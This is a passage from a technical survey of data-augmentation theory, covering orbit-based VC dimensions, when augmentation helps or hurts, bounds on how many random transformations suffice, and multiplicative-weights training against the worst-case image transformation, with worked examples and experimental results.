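People often augment their data without expecting any shift. A warehouse whose camera never moves might still train a model on tilted copies to try to reduce errors on upright photographs. Whether this helps is a separate question from the one above, and most of the theory of augmentation is about it. Shao and colleagues study it for families of transformations that form a group, and measure error only on the source distribution.

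Under their assumption that each example's orbit has a single correct label, one labelled photograph settles the whole orbit, so the number of inputs that a class can label freely is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. They replace the VC dimension with two smaller numbers:

- The *VC dimension across orbits*, $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$, is the largest number of inputs, all from different orbits, that $H$ can label in every possible way.
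- The *VC dimension of orbits*, $\mathrm{VC}_{o}$, has the same definition, except that each labelling must come from a predictor that gives a single answer throughout the orbit of each of those inputs.

Suppose there are $k$ upright images, each of which the group can turn to $n$ different angles, and a class flexible enough to label all $nk$ pictures in any way. Its VC dimension is $nk$. A set of inputs from different orbits can contain only one picture of each image, so $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ is $k$. The class also includes every predictor that ignores the angle, so $\mathrm{VC}_o$ is $k$ too. The two numbers differ for a stranger class, in which every predictor gives an upright image and its upside-down version different labels. With 100 images and four rotations, the dimensions are:

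| Class | VC dimension | Across orbits | Of orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labellings of the 400 pictures | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Upright and upside-down always differ | 300 | 100 | 0 |

The gap can be infinite. Suppose the inputs are the points of a circle, the group contains all rotations, and $H$ contains every possible labelling. Then the VC dimension of $H$ is infinite. But the whole circle is one orbit, so both of the other dimensions are 1, and one labelled point is enough.

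Suppose some predictor in $H$ is right on the source and all its transformed copies. Shao and colleagues prove that augmentation then needs about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, while the usual guarantee for plain ERM requires about $\mathrm{VC}(H)/\varepsilon$. For the 400 pictures, this cuts the requirement to roughly a quarter.

A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that augmentation helps, since plain ERM might also benefit from the invariance even without augmentation. A construction rules this out. Take $k$ inputs that $H$ can label in every way, and let a group split them into two orbits, in one of $2^k$ possible ways. A learner given the group needs only one label from each orbit, while a learner without it can only guess the label of each input it hasn't seen. For every class $H$, there is a group for which $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ is at most 5, but any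 learner without information about the group still needs on the order of $\mathrm{VC}(H)/\varepsilon$ examples.

### Why augmentation is not optimal

Augmentation uses the invariance of the training examples but ignores that of the test input. An example adapted from Shao and colleagues shows how this can harm learning. The inputs are the integers from 1 to 20 and their negatives, and the group flips signs, so 7 and −7 form one orbit. Each predictor in $H$ labels exactly ten of the positive numbers "+" and everything else "−". One of these predictors is correct, but the learner doesn't know which. The source is uniform over the ten positive numbers that the correct predictor labels "−". It also labels their negatives "−", so it is invariant on the orbits of all the source's inputs.

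After five different examples, 15 positive numbers remain unseen, and the source can produce five of them. A learner that must return a member of $H$ has to answer "+" on ten of the 15. On average, these ten include 3.3 of the five that the source can produce, which gives a source error of 33%. Augmentation doesn't help, because the copies it adds are negative numbers labeled "−", which every member of $H$ already labels correctly.

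But a learner can solve this problem without any data. If the source can produce 7, the correct predictor gives 7 and −7 the same label. Every predictor in $H$ labels −7 "−", so the correct label for 7 must also be "−", and the same goes for any other test input. In this example $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}$ is 10 and $\mathrm{VC}_o$ is 0.

The optimal learner of Shao and colleagues makes this kind of inference in general. It builds on the *one-inclusion graph*, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth used in 1994 for learning without transformations. Each node of the graph is a labelling that some member of $H$ gives to the $m$ training inputs and the one test input, and an edge joins two nodes that differ on exactly one input. The learner is given every label except the test input's, so at most two nodes match the given labels. If only one matches, the learner uses it to predict the test label. If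 two match, an edge joins them, and the learner chooses the node pointed to by an arrow it placed on that edge beforehand.

Everything depends on how the arrows point. For thresholds on three numbers in increasing order, the graph is a single line:

$$(-,-,-)\;\to\;(-,-,+)\;\to\;(-,+,+)\;\to\;(+,+,+).$$

Suppose the truth is $(-,-,+)$. If the third number is the test input, the first and second nodes fit, and the arrow between them leads to the truth. If the first number is the test input, only the truth fits. If the second number is the test input, the arrow leads away from the truth and the learner makes a mistake. Each mistake corresponds to an arrow leaving the true node, and on this line at most one arrow leaves each node. The 1994 theorem shows that for a class of VC dimension $d$, the learner can always place the arrows so that at most $d$ leave each node. Since the test input is equally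 likely to be any of the $m+1$ inputs, the probability of a mistake is at most $d/(m+1)$.

Shao and colleagues keep only the labellings that come from predictors that give one label to the whole orbit of each of the $m+1$ inputs, including the test input. The remaining labellings have dimension at most $\mathrm{VC}_o$, so the error is at most $\mathrm{VC}_o/(m+1)$. They also prove that no learner can do better in general, apart from a factor that depends on the required confidence. In the example with signs, only the all-"−" labelling remains, and the learner is always right.

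This result mostly shows what is possible. The learner must build a new graph for every test input, and for a dimension of 10 and 1,000 inputs, the bound on the number of nodes is about $2\times10^{24}$. Shao and colleagues suggest that the result gives some theoretical support to methods that adapt a model to each test input. It also covers families that are not groups, as long as they contain the identity. Their guarantee for augmentation does not cover such families, and they leave open what the right guarantee is for augmentation with arbitrary transformations. The 775 maps of the running example are not a group, so the augmentation guarantee does not apply to them.

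### When augmentation hurts

So far we have assumed that some predictor in $H$ is correct on the source data and on every transformed copy. If the best predictor for the source is wrong on the copies, augmentation can do harm.

Shao and colleagues give an example in which photographs of land birds always have land in the background and photographs of water birds always have water. The transformation swaps only the background, so it preserves the label. But suppose $H$ contains only two predictors, and both use only the background. When the background is water, the first predicts "water bird" and the second predicts "land bird".

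On the original photographs, the first predictor is always right and the second is always wrong, so plain ERM needs only one example to choose correctly. Augmentation adds a copy of each photograph with the other background and the same label. Each predictor is then right on one of the two versions, so both have a training error of 50%, however many photographs the learner collects. If the learner breaks the tie by choosing the second predictor, its error on the source is 100%.

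Any learner that is given only the enlarged set, and not told which pictures are the originals, has the same problem as ERM. It cannot tell which background went with which bird. It can remember the birds it has seen, but it can only guess on a new one, so it needs a number of examples proportional to the number of different photographs. Shao and colleagues define another dimension that measures how many examples such learners need, and show that it can exceed the VC dimension of $H$ by any amount. A learner that keeps the originals apart from the copies avoids the problem, and they give two such learners, each needing only about $\mathrm{VC}_{ao}/\varepsilon$ examples.

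If the learner must cope with swapped backgrounds, both predictors in the example have a worst-case error of 100%, because each is always wrong under one of the two maps. The remedy is a class whose predictors can use the bird itself. Whether augmentation does harm can therefore depend on the goal. Suppose one predictor makes no errors on upright pictures but has a 50% error at each rotation of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, while another has a 20% error at all four orientations. Augmentation with equal numbers of copies selects the second, because its average error is 20% and the first's is 37.5%. This raises the error on upright pictures from 0 to 20% but lowers the worst-case error from 50% to 20%.

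### The cost of training on a different distribution

The bird example is an extreme case of a general difficulty, which is that the enlarged training set no longer follows the source distribution. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a bound that includes this difficulty as one of three terms. The learner has $m$ original examples, draws $s$ random maps from a distribution $\mu$ over the family, and applies all of them to each example. Write $\bar D$ for the distribution of a randomly transformed example, which is the average of $T(D)$ over $\mu$. The bound limits the expected difference between the trained predictor's error on the source and its error on the enlarged training set. For errors that count as 0 or 1, the difference is at most

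$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(D,\bar D)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\text{data};\hat h)}{m}}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E\sqrt{\frac{2\,I_i(\text{maps};\hat h)}{s}}\right).$$

Here $I$ is the *mutual information* between two random quantities, which is zero if they are independent and grows with how much can be inferred about one from the other. The second term is small if the predictor depends little on the particular examples in the training set. The third term, where $I_i$ is the mutual information given example $i$, is small if the predictor depends little on which maps the learner drew.

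For a class of 1,000 predictors, the mutual information in the second term is at most $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$, so with 10,000 examples the term is at most 1.9 percentage points. For the third term, Bouyahia and colleagues use the logarithm of the number of maps in the family as the limit. This step does not hold in general, because that is the most information one random map can carry, and $s$ independent maps can carry up to $s$ times as much. The limit of 6.9 from the number of predictors still holds, since no quantity can share more information with the predictor than the predictor contains. With 100 random maps, it limits the third term to 18.6 percentage points. If the learner applies every map in the family, no maps are drawn at random and the term disappears.

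The first term causes the most trouble. Suppose the learner uses the 775 maps equally often, including the identity, and no transformed picture could also be an original. The originals then make up 1/775 of the enlarged distribution, the KL divergence is $\ln775\approx6.65$, and the term is 1.82. Two error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous. Even if half of the enlarged set were originals, the term would be 0.59. This is another form of the KL divergence's weakness described in the first section.

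If the goal is a low average error over the maps instead of a low error on the source, the first term drops out, and the other two give a meaningful guarantee when $m$ and $s$ are large enough. This guarantee still applies only to the average error $A(h)$.

Bouyahia and colleagues use the bound to describe a trade-off. Stronger transformations make the predictor depend less on individual examples but move the enlarged distribution further from the source. They calculate both effects exactly for a learner that estimates the mean of a bell-shaped distribution from copies with added noise. As the noise grows, the bound's second term shrinks to zero and its first term grows without limit. In one dimension, noise with the same spread as the data already makes the first term 22% of the largest possible loss.

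They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, with random rotations and shifts of increasing strength. They estimated the three terms of the bound with auxiliary neural networks. The estimated bound rose with the strength of the transformations and followed the measured gap. The KL term dominated, while the two information terms stayed roughly constant. The bound therefore mostly reflected how far the copies had moved from the originals, and the experiments gave less support to the other half of the trade-off.

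### How many copies are enough

Training on every transformed copy is infeasible when the family is large. For example, a list of 20 items has $20!\approx2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, ask how many randomly chosen transformations are needed to do as well as the whole group.

They study how to estimate a numerical function when the learner chooses from a space of functions with $r$ dimensions. The functions in this space that do not change under any map in the group form a smaller space with $r_{\text{inv}}$ dimensions. For example, suppose the warehouse wants to predict a crate's weight from a list of the volumes of its 20 parcels, using a linear function. Such a function has 20 coefficients and a constant, so $r=21$. The order of the list should not affect the prediction, which is true of a linear function only if all its coefficients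 are equal. That leaves one common coefficient and the constant, so $r_{\text{inv}}=2$.

With $m$ examples and $s$ random maps applied to each, the expected squared error has the order of

$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{m}+\frac{r}{ms}.$$

The formula doesn't include the size of the group. Its first term is what full augmentation achieves, and its second falls to the same size once $s$ reaches $r/r_{\text{inv}}$, which is 10.5 here. So about 11 random orders do as well as all $2.4\times10^{18}$, up to constant factors.

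The reason is easy to follow for the method that Tahmasebi and colleagues analyse, which estimates each coordinate of the function by a plain average over the training examples. Because the method only takes averages, training on copies gives the same result as training once and then averaging the estimated function over the $s$ maps. Suppose the true function ignores the order, and split the estimate into a part that also ignores it and a remainder. Averaging leaves the first part alone. The remainder is pure error. A random reordering turns it into something whose average over all orders is zero, so averaging over $s$ independent reorderings divides its expected squared size by $s$. In the crate example, if noise in the measured weights is the main source of error, the total is proportional to $2+19/s$:

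| Random orders applied to each list | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 11 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| All $20!$ | 2 |

Increasing the number of orders from one to 11 removes most of the error that augmentation can remove. Using more than 11 improves the result by less than half.

Drawing one set of maps and reusing it for every function in the space increases the number of maps needed by a factor of about $\log r$, or $\log|G|$ for a group $G$ with fewer than $r$ members. Exact invariance can require far more maps. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the space of functions is rich enough to react to every feature of the ordering, only an equal average over the whole group gives exact invariance. The space of linear functions is not that rich, and for the crate the 20 cyclic shifts of the list are enough because together they put each coefficient in each position exactly once.

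The result extends to classifiers that predict "+" when the estimated function is positive. Their error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about the square root of the expression above, so the same number of maps is enough.

However, the theorem assumes that the group leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. For the crate, this means that every order of the same 20 volumes is equally likely in the data. Then $T(D)=D$ for every reordering $T$, so there is no shift. The theorem is about learning more from the same number of examples. It does not cover a warehouse that trains on upright photographs and then tilts its camera, and it would not cover the crate if the clerk always listed the parcels from smallest to largest.

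### Drawing the maps once or afresh

Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, study the training process and don't assume that the data distribution is invariant. The target is the average loss over all maps in a finite group $G$, measured on a given training set. A common method draws a fresh random map at every training step. By the standard analysis, this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ maps to reach weights where the target's gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$. They instead draw one sample of maps before training and reuse it at every step, and prove that a sample size on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$ is enough.

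The weights at each step depend on the maps drawn at the start, so showing that the sample gives the right gradient at one fixed setting of the weights isn't enough. The proof shows that the gradient is nearly right at all settings simultaneously. This requires the loss to change smoothly with the weights and its gradients to belong to a suitably regular space of functions of the input.

Reusing a sample of maps reduces the number of maps drawn, but not the computation. Each step uses the entire sample of maps, and training takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, so the program processes on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^4$ transformed copies of each training example, no fewer than with fresh maps. Reuse helps when valid transformations are hard to find, for instance when the learner must first discover the symmetries of the data. For rotations in software, generating a new map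 takes almost no computation. The bound is also of little use for small groups. With 720 maps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gives a sample size of about 660 before constants, so the learner might as well use all 720. A small gradient also shows only that training has levelled off, which can happen at a high loss.

Their experiment does involve a shift. The inputs were lists of six random numbers, always in increasing order, and the task was to predict the sum. They trained a model on 128 such lists for 500 steps and tested it on 256 others, averaging the error over all 720 orders of each list. Training on a fixed sample of 16 orders gave a much lower test error than training on four, and 64 reduced it further, but by less. With 64, the error was close to that from training on all 720 orders or from drawing a new order at each of the 500 steps.

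All of these results are about averages over the maps, and a small random sample offers less protection against the worst map. If a learner draws 11 of the 775 camera positions at random, any particular position has a 1.4% chance of being in the sample. The trained predictor may well work for positions close to the sampled ones, but this doesn't follow from any of the theorems above. Covering the whole family with random draws would take about 5,600 draws on average, so for a family of this size it is more efficient to use each map once.

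## Training against the worst transformation

When no predictor in the class is right under every map, training on all the transformed copies at once can return the wrong predictor. Suppose there are two maps and two predictors with these errors:

| | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| $h_2$ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

ERM on the enlarged set counts mistakes over all the copies, so it minimises the average error and picks $h_1$. If the goal is a low worst-case error, the learner should pick $h_2$. Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of the two average errors more accurate.

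The rule that minimises the largest training error would pick $h_2$, but standard training software does not implement that rule. Montasser and colleagues show that a learner can get nearly the same guarantee by running the standard software many times on different mixtures of the maps.

### Reweighting the maps

Their method treats training as a game between a learner, who picks predictors, and an opponent, who puts weights on the maps. The opponent follows a rule called *multiplicative weights*, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997. For a family of $k$ maps, the procedure is:

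1. Give every map the weight $1/k$.
2. Build a training set from the weighted mixture. For each entry, draw a map according to the weights, draw a training example at random, apply the map to the input and keep the label. Run ERM on this set and call the result $h_r$, where $r$ is the number of the round.
3. Measure the training error of $h_r$ under every map. Multiply each map's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{error}}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
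4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $R = 8\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, with $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln k/R}=\varepsilon$.

The output is the whole list $h_1,\dots,h_R$, together with the instruction to pick one at random for each prediction.

In the two-predictor example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes 555 rounds. Assume that ERM always finds the better predictor for the mixture. Each round that returns $h_1$ multiplies the weight of $T_2$ by $e^{0.04}$, or about 1.04, before rescaling:

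| Round | Weight of $T_2$ | Error of $h_1$ on the mixture | Error of $h_2$ on the mixture | ERM returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 25% | $h_1$ |
| 2 | 51.0% | 20.4% | 25% | $h_1$ |
| 3 | 52.0% | 20.8% | 25% | $h_1$ |
| … | | | | |
| 13 | 61.8% | 24.7% | 25% | $h_1$ |
| 14 | 62.7% | 25.1% | 25% | $h_2$ |

From round 14 on, ERM returns $h_2$, whose error is the same under both maps, so the weights stop changing. The final list contains $h_1$ 13 times and $h_2$ 542 times. A predictor chosen at random from this list has 24.4% error under $T_1$ and 25.4% under $T_2$, while the best achievable worst-case error is 25%.

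The general proof combines two facts. Write $T(S)$ for the training set with $T$ applied to every input, and $Q_r$ for the weights in round $r$. Multiplicative weights guarantees that the opponent does almost as well as if it had known in advance which single map would cause the most errors over all the rounds:

$$\max_{T}\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R \mathrm{err}(h_r,T(S))\;\le\;\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R\mathbb E_{T\sim Q_r}\big[\mathrm{err}(h_r,T(S))\big]+\frac\varepsilon4 .$$

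The other fact is that ERM returns, in each round, a predictor within $\varepsilon/4$ of the best one for that round's mixture. The predictor with the smallest worst-case training error is one of the candidates, and its error on a mixture cannot exceed its largest error on any map. The right-hand side is therefore at most that smallest worst-case training error plus $\varepsilon/2$. Given enough examples for the composed class, moving from training errors to true errors adds at most the other $\varepsilon/2$. The random choice thus has error at most $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty+\varepsilon$ under every map, and the bound on the number of source examples has the same form as for the direct rule.

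This method requires a lot of computation. For the 775 maps of the running example and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 5,300 rounds. Doubling the number of maps adds only 555 rounds, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the total. In each round, the method trains a new predictor and checks it under every map. For the 46.5 million transformed MNIST digits, this requires about 250 billion predictions over all rounds.

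Real training programs also don't perform ERM exactly. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) analyses an earlier form of the reduction that allows for this. If every call returns a predictor whose loss on the mixture is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible, the random choice has a worst-case loss of at most $\alpha$ times the best achievable, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt R$.

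They tested the method on MNIST with four sets of four corruptions, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound on the extra term after 50 rounds is 0.24, which is a weak guarantee, but in the experiments reweighting gave a clearly lower worst-case loss than the same procedure with equal weights throughout. The gains levelled off as the number of rounds grew because the weights stabilized.

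*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) also replaces weighted problems with ordinary ones, as in step 2, but to solve a different robust-learning problem. It turns each weighted ERM problem into one ordinary ERM call on a synthetic dataset.

To adapt the procedure to worst-case regret, the learner first trains a specialist for each map, and step 3 then uses the amount by which the error of $h_r$ exceeds the specialist's. In the two-predictor example, the best errors on the two maps are 0% and 25%, so $h_1$ has regrets of 0 and 15 points and $h_2$ has regrets of 25 and 0. The better single predictor is now $h_1$, with a worst-case regret of 15 points. A mixture that chooses $h_1$ with probability 5/8 and $h_2$ otherwise does better, with an expected regret of 9.4 points under both maps.

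### From a random choice to a fixed predictor

The guarantee assumes that a predictor is drawn at random for each picture, and it can fail badly if the warehouse draws one when it installs the camera and keeps it. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example that carries over to maps. Suppose there are 775 predictors, each always wrong under its own map and always right under the other 774. Drawing a new one at random for each picture gives an error of 0.13% under every map, but each predictor alone has a worst-case error of 100%.

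A majority vote is a fixed predictor and avoids this problem. In the example just given, at most one predictor is wrong about any picture that a single map produces, so the vote is right. In general, if the vote is wrong on a picture, at least half the predictors on the list are wrong, so a randomly chosen one has at least a 50% chance of being wrong. The vote's error under any map is therefore at most twice that of the random choice, and its worst-case error is at most $2(\mathrm{OPT}_\infty+\varepsilon)$.

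In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) trace this factor of two to work from 1998 and note that no smaller factor holds in general. Suppose 51 of 101 predictors are wrong on the same 10% of pictures and the other 50 are never wrong. A predictor chosen at random has an error of 5.05% on average, and the majority vote has an error of 10%.

Doubling $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$ may be tolerable if it is 2%. If it is 25%, the bound is 50%, no better than a coin toss, although the vote in the two-predictor example always agrees with $h_2$ and has an error of exactly 25%. The factor of two is still a standard starting point for bounds on votes, as in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026). It is often pessimistic because it ignores correlations between the predictors' mistakes, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*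 (2025) points out, and the vote corrects predictors when they err on different pictures.

When the networks output a probability for each label, another way to combine the list is to average these probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is convex in that probability, so the averaged network's loss is never higher than the average loss of the networks on the list. Chen and colleagues use this to get a fixed predictor without the factor of two, though the guarantee covers the loss and not the number of mistakes. In their experiments with 50 networks, averaging reduced the worst-case loss from 1.25–1.31 to 0.19–0.34.

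Larsen and colleagues prove that finding a fixed predictor within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$ is computationally hard for arbitrary distributions, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, even when ERM is easy. Their proof uses pairs of distributions in which the same inputs have opposite labels. Predicting each label by a coin toss gives 50% error on every distribution. A fixed predictor can match that only if it answers "+" on exactly half the inputs in each of many overlapping sets, and finding such a split is hard.

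The difficulty disappears if an input's label follows the same distribution wherever the input appears. The learner can then pick a predictor from the list at random for each possible input and always use that predictor's answer for that input. The effects of these random choices average out over the many inputs, except for inputs that carry a lot of probability, which the learner must handle separately. Label-preserving transformations satisfy the condition if each picture has a single correct label. The condition fails when inputs with different labels collide, as sixes and nines can. The theorem also requires the set of possible inputs to be finite, as it is for digital pictures.

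### When the family is infinite

The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, so the reduction gives no guarantee for an infinite family. Montasser and colleagues argue that any method that accesses $H$ only through ERM has this problem. Suppose the source contains a single example, the number 5 with the label "−", and the maps add 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $H$ contain all threshold predictors, which output "+" for numbers at or above some cut-off, and the predictor that always outputs "−".

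Only the constant predictor is right under every map, but each call to ERM uses finitely many shifted copies. If the largest shift so far is 1,000, a threshold at 1,006 makes no training errors, and ERM may return it. This predictor is wrong under every shift of 1,001 or more. Adding larger shifts only moves the threshold further out, and choosing randomly or taking a vote among finitely many such thresholds doesn't solve the problem.

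More data would not help either. A threshold applied after a shift is still a threshold on the original number, so the composed class has VC dimension 1. A learner that could apply the direct rule to all the maps at once would find the constant predictor from the single example.

Unlimited shifts are an extreme case. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, neighbouring angles give nearly the same picture, so a fine grid may represent the whole range well. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) checked this for some of their networks in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Enlarging the grid from 775 maps to 7,500 lowered the measured accuracy only slightly. This is evidence only about those networks. A theorem would need an assumption about how predictors behave between grid points, and Montasser and colleagues leave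 it to future work to determine which assumptions would suffice.

Chen and colleagues give one sufficient condition for the opponent to follow the gradient uphill instead of keeping a weight for every map. The condition is that the maps have a numerical parameter that ranges over a convex set, and the loss is a concave function of that parameter. Every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, so moving uphill leads to the worst map. However, the loss of a neural network is not a concave function of the rotation angle.

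### Searching for the worst map in practice

Practical training programs usually search for a bad map separately for each picture. A *grid search* tries every map on a list. A *worst-of-$k$* search draws $k$ maps at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. A *gradient search* starts from a random angle and shift and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Because the chosen map can differ between pictures, these searches target the per-input error $P$ rather than the worst-case error $W$.

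Engstrom and colleagues compared the searches in a study that they first released in 2017 and published in 2019. They tested networks of that time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network classified correctly after each kind of search:

| Dataset and training | Unchanged | One random map | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
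|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, random maps | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random maps | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random maps | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

For the ordinary MNIST network, the average error over the maps is about 6%, while $P$ is 74%. The study did not measure the worst-case error, which lies between these two values.

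On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the 200-step gradient search reduced accuracy only about as much as a single random map, and much less than ten random maps. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low local peaks where the search could get stuck and, on MNIST, large flat regions with no slope to follow. Gradient searches are usually much more reliable at finding small changes to individual pixels that cause errors.

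They therefore used worst-of-10 for training. At each step, the program applies ten random maps to a picture and trains on the copy with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. Compared with training on one random map, this raised accuracy under the grid search from 95.8% to 97.3% on MNIST, from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. Training on one random map had also lowered accuracy on unchanged ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%, whereas with worst-of-10 training it was 76.1%.

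Ten draws are much more likely to find common failures than rare ones. If 20% of the maps cause an error on a picture, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one such map. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%. The search therefore becomes less effective as the network improves and failures become rarer.

The same study also tried voting at test time, where the program applies small random transformations to several copies of each picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Together with worst-of-10 training, voting brought grid accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Voting alone lowered the ordinary MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%, possibly because the random transformations can rotate a picture already tilted by 30 degrees up to another 15 degrees, further than the network can handle.

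Robey describes the same kinds of training for changes that have no simple formula, such as snowfall. A separate neural network computes the transformation, and the search covers the numbers that control how the snow looks.

### Penalising changes in the answer

Training on the worst copy requires a correct answer on that copy but doesn't directly require the network to treat the copy and the original alike. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that does. Let $f(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels, and let $x'$ be the transformed copy. One version of their training loss is

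$$\ell(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for both pictures.

They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the percentages of test pictures classified correctly under all 775 maps:

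| How the program chooses the copy | Penalty | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random map | no | 82.6 | 58.3 |
| One random map | yes | 90.9 | 73.2 |
| Worst of 10 | no | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Worst of 10 | yes | 92.7 | 77.5 |

A single random map with the penalty did slightly better than worst-of-10 without it, and took much less computation. Going from 10 draws to 20 helped little and took about three times as long. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using accuracy on the test pictures, which makes the results with the penalty look somewhat better than they should. But the penalty helped over a wide range of values of $\lambda$, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

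Gradient search was useful in training, although it is weak as a test. Training with five steps of it and a related penalty gave 78.9% on CIFAR-10. The training methods also matched or beat networks with built-in symmetry. The best such network tested on CIFAR-10 reached 71.6%, and only with random rotations added to its training data.

Yang and colleagues prove that robustness need not lower accuracy on unchanged pictures if three conditions hold: the possible versions of different pictures never overlap, all versions of a picture have the same label probabilities, and the class of predictors contains every predictor that treats all versions of a picture alike. With unlimited data, a predictor that minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture then also minimises the ordinary loss. If the first two conditions hold, a conflict like the one between $h_1$ and $h_2$ can arise only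 when the class is too small to contain a better predictor.

The experiments only partly fit this theorem. Compared with standard training, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy on unchanged pictures from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers already appear at various tilts, so learning to handle tilts also helps with its unchanged pictures.

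### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to build the maps into the network or to change the penalty, but plain augmentation remains a strong competitor. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) studies networks that estimate how a picture has been transformed and undo the change before classifying it. It describes training on random shears, scalings and rotations as hard to outperform. Its own method beat most of the alternatives, but it too required training on transformed pictures, because the original photographs varied little in angle and size. The comparison measured average accuracy on a test set of transformed pictures and did not search for the worst map.

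Building one symmetry into a network may do little to make it robust to other transformations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) changes how a convolutional network pools its features, so that an object's position matters less. This made the network much more robust to shifts in position, but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling. If objects in a warehouse's images may be both shifted and tilted, the network would still need to be trained for the tilts.

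*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) extends the penalty to attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. It uses six rotations, four scalings, four corner-stretching distortions and ten crops that imitate shifts. This list is short enough that a program can try every transformation instead of using a random or gradient search.

### An experiment with strings of bits

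Montasser and colleagues ran one small experiment of their own, with two tasks on strings of +1s and −1s. In the first, the correct label was the *parity* (the product) of a string's 18 entries, and the network had 7,000 training examples. In the second, each string had 21 entries in three blocks of seven, the label was the majority among the three blocks' products, and the network had 5,000 training examples. These training sets cover at most 2.7% and 0.24% of the possible strings, respectively.

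Parity doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so the family for the first task contained all reorderings. For the second task, it contained only those that leave the correct label unchanged. The predictor was a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. The baseline trained on the unmodified examples. The alternative trained on a random reordering of an example if the network already classified the original correctly. This is a rough substitute for the rule that minimises the largest training error. It needs little computation and does not use multiplicative weights.

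Averaged over five runs, the networks trained on reorderings learned both tasks better. This is plausible because the reorderings supply so much information. A string of 18 entries with five −1s can be reordered into any of the 8,568 strings with five −1s, so one labelled example determines the label of all of them. The $2^{18}$ possible strings fall into only 19 such groups.

But the experiment does not involve a distribution shift, because the strings were drawn uniformly and reordering their entries leaves the distribution unchanged, as in the crate example. Every predictor's worst-case error therefore equals its ordinary error on the source, as Montasser and colleagues note. The results show that known symmetries can help a network learn from few examples. To test a shift, one could use training strings whose first nine entries are always +1, since reordering would then produce strings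 that never occur in the source.

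## When the relevant transformations are not known

The training methods above treat every map on the list as one that the predictor must handle. In practice somebody compiles the list from guesses about what might happen to the camera, and a single bad guess can spoil the worst-case goal. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three predictors and three maps:

| | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | Largest error |
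|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1% | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| $h_2$ | 1% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| $h_3$ | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

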